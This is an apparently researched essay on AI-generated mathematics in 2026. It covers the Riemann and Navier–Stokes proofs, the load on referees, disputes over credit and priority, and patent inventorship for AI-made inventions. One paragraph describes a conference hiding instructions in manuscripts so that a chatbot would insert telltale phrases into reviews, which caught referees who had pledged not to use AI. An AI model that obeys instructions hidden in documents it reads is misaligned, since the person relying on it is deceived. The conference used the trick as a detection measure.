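Buzzard wasn't doubting the proof. An explanation would name a few ideas that force the zeros onto the line, and would let an expert predict where else those ideas might work. Seventeen million lines of code provide such an explanation only if someone can find those ideas in them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a prose version ran past 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real length was about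 60,000. Even that is far too long for anyone to referee.

People immediately began to shorten, explain and extend the proof, mostly with AI. McBurnett lists the work done by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the code to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that identifies exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Axiom extended the method to many related functions, though the result still depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised.

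That is far quicker than mathematicians would have managed alone, and it is evidence that AI speeds up more than the first stage. It is less clear whether anyone now understands the proof. An AI system wrote much of the exposition, and a clear 45-page outline may make readers feel they know why the theorem holds even if they couldn't apply the argument to a new problem. Axiom's extension doesn't show that anyone understands the proof either, since AI can do that work too.

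AI has also sped up the checking of human work. On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo published a 940-page proof of his own, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents formalised it in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he wanted to prove. A journal might have taken a year or more to find this flaw.

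### Does a proof need someone who can explain it?

Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He writes that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and hold that an argument must be shareable and give people insight to count as a proof. Tao also quotes a 1994 essay by the topologist William Thurston, who thought that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by meeting a quota of theorems.

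The case against the rule is that many people who use a theorem only need it to be true. Number theorists have written a great many papers that begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. All those results became unconditional in November, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof for that to happen. A programmer who wants a guarantee that a test for prime numbers never makes a mistake is in the same position. (The practical gain is small here, because the tests that people already use are fast and almost never wrong.)

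Withholding such a result would also waste effort, since other people would go on trying to prove it. And mathematicians have long accepted some proofs that no single person can explain from beginning to end. The classification of finite simple groups took about a hundred authors and many thousands of pages. But each part had someone who could explain it, which is not true of the code Alpöge released.

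The rule works better as a condition for publishing in a journal than as a condition for using a result. A public register could list a certified theorem as true and free to use, and a journal could wait to publish it until somebody can explain it. Tao includes a registry for formalised proofs among the new institutions he favours. Some companies already divide the work this way. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals had accepted proofs found by Axiom's AI, each with an article written by people.

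Weinreich doubts that mathematicians will want to do the explaining. Checking a flood of AI papers "sounds boring", he writes, and editors already struggle to find even one referee for excellent work. He also thinks people come to understand an argument by writing it up, so a reader or referee will never know it as well as an author would. He points out that Tao disclosed that his published "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is certain to win one game or draw both, but learns nothing.

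The comparison is too harsh on Tao, who could judge which of the AI's thoughts made sense and ask for better ones. It may fit a beginner, who has no way to tell which make sense. Tao's test of giving a talk would catch many such beginners if the audience asked hard questions.

Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, suggests that journals could certify anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as an author would, even long after its publication. He admits that this would take an immense amount of time, because explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course. At that rate, the October release would need 722 courses. Mathematicians will have to choose carefully what to study and set aside most of the release, which they may never need to understand.

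### More papers and better prose

Other sciences also have more papers to read, though in those fields AI has mostly helped people write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed about two million preprints posted on three servers between 2018 and mid-2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and dated each author's adoption of AI from the first such abstract. They then compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

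Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50 per cent more on servers for biology and social science. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, at 43 to 89 per cent. They probably used to lose a lot of time writing in English, so part of the increase is a welcome correction of that disadvantage.

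The study also found that good writing has become a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of later journal publication among papers that showed no sign of AI, but with a lower chance among papers written with AI. Busy editors and readers had been using style to judge quickly how much care went into a paper, and it now misleads them just when they have more papers to sort.

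None of this shows that AI caused the whole increase. A researcher with several nearly finished papers, whose output would have risen anyway, has a good reason to start using a writing tool. The detector also misses people who edit the AI's text thoroughly. The data end in mid-2024, so they cover help with writing and provide almost no evidence about AI agents that do the research.

### Wider impact with a narrower focus

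Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 onwards. They used a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers had applied AI methods, and experts checked a sample of its choices. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their own projects 1.37 years sooner.

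To measure focus, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. The papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of that space than the others. Papers citing the same piece of AI research were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another, so work clustered around popular results without forming a connected discussion. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data.

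The career figures are the easiest to misread, because scientists who took up AI early may have been more ambitious, better funded or in larger teams, and any of these would raise their output without AI. The narrowing is small. If AI lets people publish far more, science as a whole could still cover more ground, even though each batch of AI papers is less varied. Most of the data also predate today's language models, so "AI" here often means a program that classifies images or predicts a property from a table of measurements.

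The result fits an earlier warning by anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist M. J. Crockett. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe three mistakes scientists may make when they rely on AI. They may think they understand a phenomenon because they have a tool that predicts it. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. And they may treat AI as having no point of view, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists could then produce more while understanding less.

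Their evidence comes mostly from psychology, where experiments have found that people mistake knowledge they can easily look up for their own. They did not measure these illusions in working scientists. Hao's figures are relevant only to the second illusion, and a narrower choice of topics doesn't show that scientists failed to notice the narrowing.

Some researchers expect AI to widen inquiry instead. The MIT mathematicians Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whom McBurnett quotes, think it will help people ask better questions "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". (Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July 2026.) Kusumegi's team also found that authors who adopted AI cited a more varied literature, with more books and more recent work. Robots made it practical to test Tammann's rule on a thousand pairs of solids, which chemists had never done by hand. These findings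 are compatible with Hao's, because scientists can read more widely and test old rules more thoroughly while more of them work on the same well-measured topics.

### Too few referees

AI conferences have had the heaviest load. The International Conference on Learning Representations received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, and its referees wrote nearly 76,000 reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of those reviews entirely. Its software can make mistakes, and the company benefits from alarming figures, but even half that share would mean thousands of reviews that may not reflect any person's judgment.

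Most of the new rules deal with disclosure and responsibility. Many journals, including *Nature*, do not accept AI systems as authors and ask referees not to upload confidential manuscripts to chatbots. In mathematics, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for authors to disclose the tools they used, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. If authors comply, this would save referees some work.

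ArXiv checks submissions only lightly. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has refereed them, because AI had made such papers very easy to produce. The rule leaves the checking to volunteer referees at journals and conferences.

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning had some referees agree not to use AI and tried to enforce the agreement by hiding instructions in the manuscripts that would make a chatbot insert particular phrases into a review. It caught several hundred referees and rejected 497 papers on which they were authors. This method catches only referees who give a chatbot the whole file, so it would miss one who skims the paper and asks AI to expand a few notes.

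Tao would let software reject papers with missing references or no adequate verification, and keep human referees for the rest. This would save expert time but not add to it. Paying mathematicians to spend a term on one important proof could add to it. OpenAI has said that it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, though it did not say how much it would spend or who would choose the results.

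## Credit, careers and control of the results

Referees mostly work unpaid, and few mathematicians have been hired for explaining someone else's theorem. Science rewards people mainly for being the first to discover something, and an AI model can now make the discovery before they do.

### How priority pays scientists

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists fight so often over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that scientists are expected to do original work and get little for it except recognition. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone can use it, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton doubted that vanity explained the fights, because modest people joined them too, and so did friends who had nothing to gain.

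Naming a theorem after someone is one form of credit. Enayat (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that such names tie a result to a person and a school of thought. Mathematicians, models, formal libraries and companies all contribute to an AI-generated proof, so it is hard to say whose name belongs on it.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why rewarding researchers with credit works. A university can't pay for effort directly because it can't see how hard someone is thinking, but it can see results. Rewarding only the first person to find a result gives researchers a reason to work hard and, because they have to publish to claim the credit, a reason to share what they find. The second person to find the same thing gets almost nothing, since the world gains little from a second copy.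 This makes research a risky way to earn a living, and universities reduce the risk by paying a salary for teaching.

Suppose a mathematician has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem in two years. If an AI company has a 75 per cent chance of solving it sooner, whatever the mathematician does, the mathematician's chance of getting credit falls to 10 per cent. The attempt would still require as much work as before. Other people get the theorem earlier, but the mathematician has much less reason to start, and the field may lose the skill that the attempt would have built.

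The incentive to disclose weakens as well. A company earns money from customers, so it can announce a result for the publicity and keep the method to itself. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Scientific American. Researchers also have more to lose by discussing a half-finished idea, because anyone with a strong enough model might finish it within days.

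### The theorem economy

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks his profession was rewarding the wrong thing all along. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes an unwritten code under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

His main example is his own career. He considers a set of definitions, in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, to be some of his best work. Once he had the definitions right, the main theorem was easy to prove. One of the definitions was later key to his solution of a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, but he became known for the solution rather than the definitions.

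Like Tao, Bessis thinks that solving a hard problem used to be good evidence of new ideas. Committees could also count theorems much more easily than insights, so rewarding theorems worked tolerably well. AI can now produce a theorem without giving anyone the concepts. If mathematicians continue to get credit only for theorems, Bessis warns, they risk being "demonetized" within a few years.

Bessis gives an early example from formalisation. Mathlib's volunteers were partway through a multi-year project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing. The company Math Inc built on their work, then announced its own AI-written version, which was about 200,000 lines long and had no structure that others could easily reuse. Somebody could still make it useful, but Bessis argues that the company had already collected the reward for being first and left none for cleaning it up.

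Even before AI, people could remove one another's incentive to write out a proof by claiming the result first. Bessis announced what he calls his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide and never wrote out the proof. He later realised that his claim had left no one else with a reason to write it out.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, disagrees that problem-solving is only a proxy. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to develop concepts, he writes, while others, including himself, develop concepts in order to solve problems. AI directly threatens the second group's goal, and better rewards for exposition won't restore it. Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and noticed that if you keep taking differences between successive nth powers, you eventually reach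 a constant. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them at school.

Bessis's career also suggests that counting theorems was never a very accurate way to judge mathematical work, since by his own account it ranked his results in the wrong order. A replacement could often be wrong and still be an improvement.

### Judging people in person

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to end an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication lists. They want departments to judge people through sustained contact. Committees would give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and would stop treating papers alone as decisive. They also see exposition and the repair of existing literature as important work for mathematicians.

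An oral examination is hard to fake. Someone who has only passed along a model's proof will struggle when an examiner changes one of the assumptions and asks which parts of the proof no longer hold. Departments could adopt such examinations quickly for their own doctoral students, because supervisors already meet them regularly.

Hiring is harder. If 300 people apply for a job and two professors spend an hour with each, filling the post takes 600 hours of professors' time, or fifteen working weeks. Examining a shortlist of 20 takes only 40 hours, but a committee first has to choose the 20, traditionally from publication lists and letters of recommendation. If publication lists are now a weaker sign of ability, the letters will count for more, and a letter helps most when the reader knows its author.

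That could bring back favouritism. Merton thought science should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it, and the way mathematicians judged theorems came close to that ideal. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. He was famous within weeks, because experts only had to check the proof. If an unknown author produced a similar paper today, people would suspect that an AI model had written it.

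Live talks also favour confident speakers and people fluent in English. Some of the researchers in Asia who gained most in Kusumegi's study of AI writing tools would be at a disadvantage again if committees relied on conversation.

Departments can limit the damage by asking every candidate the same questions and agreeing in advance how to mark the answers. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed decades of research on hiring and found that structured interviews of this kind predicted job performance much better than unstructured ones. Those studies covered ordinary jobs, and nobody has shown that such interviews can predict how good a candidate's research will be over the next decade.

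### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 mathematicians argued publicly about what credit should mean when models do the work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent about a year working together privately on equations for fluid flow, using AI from several companies, without official backing from either employer. The dates below come from The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

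| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction |
| 22 August | They have a version verified in Lean and start making it readable |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen and sets its agents to work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
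| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction |
| 6 September | The two sides talk |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge release their results just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

The two sides agree on part of the credit. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic, but The Pioneer reports that the participants' accounts of the conversations differ. OpenAI says it had offered to release the results together and acknowledge the pair's priority.

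The pair had also been using OpenAI's tools for their unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the central question as whether researchers can do that safely. OpenAI denied all allegations about where its proof came from, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It also points out that its Euler result concerns a different case, with no outside force.

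No public evidence shows that OpenAI used their work. But a researcher deciding whether to type an unpublished idea into a chatbot needs more than an assurance that such use is unlikely. Even if nothing else leaked, the rumour was useful. OpenAI says the rumour helped inspire the effort, much as later atomic bomb programmes benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had the strongest claim to the underlying idea, belonged to neither team. They had developed a method that adds infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the sum blows up. Their sum needed a rough outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work and that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that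 Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize.

A strict priority rule gives most of the credit to whoever takes the last step. That was less unfair when the last step was usually the hardest and the person taking it had to understand the earlier ones. OpenAI took the last step with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, and Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars. If companies can complete last steps by paying for computing, researchers have less reason to publish a promising method before they have finished with it.

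The race also hurt the writing. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to polish their papers but released them early after word reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one was "AI slop". *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post from the time of the dispute, suggests that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow the ethical standards of experimental science. As well as a proof, they might have to publish the prompts, the sources the agents read and the computing used.

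### What the Leiden Declaration asks

Mathematicians had anticipated much of this. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Alper, Barany and colleagues published on 2 June, asks authors to disclose their tools and computing resources in a section of each paper. Under the declaration, human authors remain solely responsible for errors and missing citations, even where a model wrote the argument. They should also look for the earlier work that the model drew on, and say so if they can't trace it.

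Under the declaration, credit belongs only to people, not to automated systems. That suits a mathematician who uses a model as an assistant, but it works badly when invention itself is delegated. If a hiring committee credits the people who ran 10,000 agents, it is partly rewarding access to computers. Khanna, Putterman and Song handled this well in their spanning-tree paper by taking responsibility for the proof and stating that AI had supplied its main ideas. Other authors will do the same only if they can do so without losing out on jobs.

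The declaration also asks mathematicians to insist on peer-reviewed publication rather than accept a press release or blog post. It also calls on publishers to let authors keep their work out of training data. Nobody can enforce any of this on a company, and the declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. Journals and funders have more power over academics, who depend on them for publication and funding.

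### How students and researchers reacted

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration warning that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao (2026) introduced it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the objections would look worse over time because mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

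Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk Ken Ono gave at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom, told about 150 students and academics that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated. They responded with anger and frustration. *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* (Ball, 2026) reports that the audience at a Royal Society meeting in late October applauded when someone accused AI companies of acting in bad faith.

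These are anecdotes, and the signatures come only from people who chose to sign. They show that many mathematicians are alarmed, but not what share, or whether students are leaving. Etingof and Gerovitch say that some young people are reconsidering a career in mathematics, but give no number. There seems to be no representative survey yet, and enrolment figures for autumn 2026 would reveal little, because most of those students had accepted their places before September. Applications for 2027 will be more informative, though cuts in university funding will make them hard to interpret.

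### Who controls the results

In a 1942 essay, Merton also described a norm that scientific findings belong to everyone. He called it "communism", in the sense of common ownership, and treated secrecy as its opposite. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* applies a similar idea to proofs. A proof may be long and difficult, but in principle people shouldn't need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it.

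OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, so anyone can study and use it. Outsiders could not use the unreleased model that found it, and few mathematics departments could have paid for the computing. The company also chose which problems to attack. Alper, Barany and colleagues worry that questions will get attention because AI can handle them, regardless of their importance, and call for public laboratories and computing that don't depend on industry. They acknowledge that companies offer good pay and resources while universities are short of money, which makes it harder for public laboratories to keep staff.

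The companies' control is incomplete, however. Khanna, Putterman and Song worked with a publicly available model, and the results in OpenAI's October release took little compute on average. The companies' advantage is largest on the hardest problems and in the months before they release a model.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld results altogether. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They have restricted access to the findings, according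 to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, and are keeping their methods and the dates of the discoveries private for now, according to Lü (2026) in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*.

The security case for withholding the details is strong. A software company can often fix an ordinary bug within weeks, but a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method means replacing that method wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. Publishing the details now would help attackers immediately. Defenders mainly need to know what to switch to, and the government has already told them.

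The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had also asked the companies to pause this research, though their statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers come to trust a system when many people have tried to break it and failed, so a pause would also delay testing replacements. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

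The history of encryption supports her too. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the method now known as RSA, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977 and published it, so it carries their initials. GCHQ lost its advantage after four years, but Cocks went without public credit for another twenty.

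Merton wasn't writing about findings that could expose millions of people's messages, so his norm doesn't settle the December case, but it does suggest that the companies should have to justify keeping the mathematics secret. Outsiders have to take the companies' word that the threat isn't immediate, and they have no date by which the mathematics will become public. Independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and recommend a date, based on how quickly the most important systems move to the new standards.

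## Patents when no human conceived the invention

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest, Shamir and Adleman worked, patented RSA in 1983. American companies needed a licence to use the method until 2000, but anyone could read the patent to learn how RSA worked. GCHQ's earlier invention did not block the patent, because the agency had kept it secret.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from application. King describes the bargain as temporary exclusivity in exchange for public disclosure. The public would gain little from a patent on something it already had or could easily have worked out, so the invention must be new and not obvious to people in the field. The application must explain to those people how to make and use the invention, and it must name the inventor.

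### Conception and the Thaler cases

Under US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Conception requires an idea definite enough that a person of ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research, so a general goal or research plan doesn't count.

An inventor can conceive something without knowing whether it will work. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT, and researchers at the National Institutes of Health then showed that it was active against the virus. In 1994 the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, held that the company's scientists had conceived the treatment before those tests.

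Stephen Thaler, who builds AI systems, tested whether a machine could be the inventor on a patent. In July 2019 he applied for US patents on a flashing light and a drinks container with a fractal shape. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both and said he had contributed nothing to their conception. Inventors must normally swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

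The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and uses "himself or herself" for that individual but never "itself". Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

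The USPTO had not challenged Thaler's account of how DABUS worked, so the court never examined whether the system had invented anything by itself. The judges also left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, a much more common situation.

### One molecule under two sets of guidance

The USPTO took up that question in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024), which borrowed a test for joint inventors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. The test requires each inventor to contribute significantly to the conception. The contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what is already known. The USPTO applied this test even to one person working with an AI system, although the AI could not legally be named as an inventor.

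In November 2025, under a new director, the office withdrew this approach. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the *Pannu* test only to comparisons between people. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases. When one person works with AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The system returns a new structure, and the chemist has it made and finds that it works. Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist was probably not an inventor, because neither posing a problem nor recognising a good answer was normally enough. Under the 2025 guidance, an inventor must have had a definite idea of the molecule. The chemist had none before the system answered, but could draw the structure afterwards. Unless reading the answer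 counts as conception, in which case anyone who reads an AI's output first can be an inventor, nobody conceived the molecule.

| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Named a target and accepted the AI's molecule | Probably not an inventor | Unclear |
| Wrote a detailed prompt to draw out a particular solution | Possibly an inventor | Unclear, if the structure still came as a surprise |
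| Changed the AI's molecule into a better one | Probably an inventor | Probably an inventor of the new molecule |
| Only owned or maintained the AI system | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |

The third row follows the USPTO's 2024 worked example, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*. In it, a professor uses an AI system to rank about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly they should bind to a mutated protein. She and a postdoctoral fellow then alter the best one so that it binds more selectively. Both are inventors, but the colleague who ran the software and the one who trained and maintained it for general use are not.

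Lawyers disagree about how much the 2025 guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) say it changes what examiners focus on but not the underlying rules, since it rests on the same court decisions as the earlier guidance. Foley Hoag's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) predicts a lower and more flexible threshold. As written, the new test could be harder to meet for someone working alone, who must now have conceived the whole invention instead of contributing significantly to it. Applicants will probably still find it easier, because examiners no longer have to weigh the person's contribution against the AI's.

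Older disputes between people might help the chemist. The patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman discuss several in *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, an article in the law review IDEA (2026). In a 1970 case, a researcher who tested compounds and confirmed that one was active was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure. But in a 2016 case, the researcher who picked the active structure from several candidates was the inventor, because nobody had conceived it before. If only people can conceive, an AI's list of candidates is not an earlier conception, so a chemist who finds the active one resembles the inventor in the 2016 case. Goldstein and Holman think instead that the human's conception is incomplete when an AI supplies the structure.

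Their real examples show how much the human share can vary. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported that AI had generated nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics, 22 of which went forward for synthesis and testing. One of these, DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and nobody on the team had known its structure before the AI produced it. In another 2025 study, an AI ranked approved drugs as treatments for the rare disorder Castleman's disease and put adalimumab first. But researchers had identified the signalling protein TNF as a promising target, and doctors already used adalimumab to block TNF. A person could easily have gone from TNF to adalimumab, so it is much easier to credit people with this idea than with DN1.

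### Who would find out?

If no person conceived an invention, nobody can validly patent it in the United States. Yet the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reports that in most countries applicants don't have to explain how they made the invention. Unlike a human colleague, an AI system left off an application can't go to court. King warns that organisations may credit employees with broad contributions to discoveries that machines largely made.

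The truth about whether a person or an AI conceived an invention is most likely to come out when the patent's owner sues someone. A company accused of copying a drug has good reason to demand the owner's prompts and model logs, and to question the named inventors under oath. That could happen ten years after the application, and only for patents valuable enough to litigate. Inventors therefore have a reason to be less candid than Khanna, Putterman and Song were about their spanning-tree algorithm, because a statement that AI had generated the main ideas would be useful evidence for anyone challenging a patent.

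A recent case has made lawyers more nervous. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), decided on 2 April, the Federal Circuit held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct it. Fortress Iron held patents on ready-made panels for garden railings. During the lawsuit, it acknowledged that two employees of a Chinese company had helped to solve a problem with the cables and should have been named as inventors. It found one of them, but the other had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details. A court could not correct the patents without giving him notice and a chance to be heard.

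Goldstein and Holman see the same problem for AI. They argue that if an AI system contributed enough that a human in its place would be a joint inventor, the list of inventors is wrong, and the owner can't correct it because the law doesn't allow AI on the list. A good reply is that the missing man was legally an inventor and an AI system is not, so leaving it off the list omits no inventor. The USPTO took that view even in 2024. The greater danger for owners is that a court finds that the named people did not conceive the invention, which would leave the owners with nobody to name instead.

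In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that buyers and investors should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk and include it in the price. If a patent would be worth $100 million when valid and has a 20 per cent chance of failing for this reason, its expected value is $80 million before legal costs. The 20 per cent is hard to estimate because there are no decided cases to base it on.

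### Other countries

Thaler filed his applications in many countries, so courts around the world have considered much the same facts.

| Place | Outcome |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person |
| European Patent Office | Its appeal board reached the same conclusion in 2021 |
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor in June 2024, but let Thaler name himself and mention DABUS |
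| Japan | The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026 |
| China | The patent office accepts only natural persons |
| Australia | A judge accepted DABUS in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022 |
| South Africa | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021 |

South Africa's grant is a weak precedent because its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention qualifies before registering a patent. The grant also doesn't help Thaler in the United States. Applicants there can normally claim the date of an earlier foreign application, but the USPTO doesn't allow it if that application names AI as the sole inventor.

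The judges in the British ruling said they were not deciding whether advances made by an autonomous machine are patentable (Insurance Journal, 2023). The European Patent Office requires applicants to name a person as the inventor but, as Shchetynin and colleagues note, does not check whether that person invented anything.

The German court reached a practical compromise by accepting a form on which Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. This at least lets applicants be honest about the machine's role. The court reasoned that no known system looks for inventions without some human preparation or influence. That is probably still true, but the influence may now amount to choosing a question and starting the agents. Malte Köllner, a patent attorney for DABUS, wrote in World IP Review that the decision offers a path for the rest of Europe.

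Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected Thaler's case in January 2025 and suggested new legislation on AI inventions. SOFTIC, a Japanese centre that follows software law, also hopes for such legislation. None of these rulings decided what happens when a person signs the patent application as inventor but an AI made the invention.

### When the ordinary expert has an AI

Patent examiners and courts also use the person of ordinary skill to judge whether an invention was obvious. This imagined practitioner knows all the relevant published work, which no real practitioner does, but has only average ingenuity.

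The leading American case on obviousness is *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), which concerned a patent combining an adjustable car accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor. Both parts already existed. Lower courts had looked for a specific reason in earlier work to combine them. The Supreme Court found this approach too rigid and held that a skilled designer would have seen the benefit of the combination. It wrote that the ordinary practitioner has "ordinary creativity" and is "not an automaton". An idea may also be obvious if it was one of a few predictable options that a practitioner would naturally have tried.

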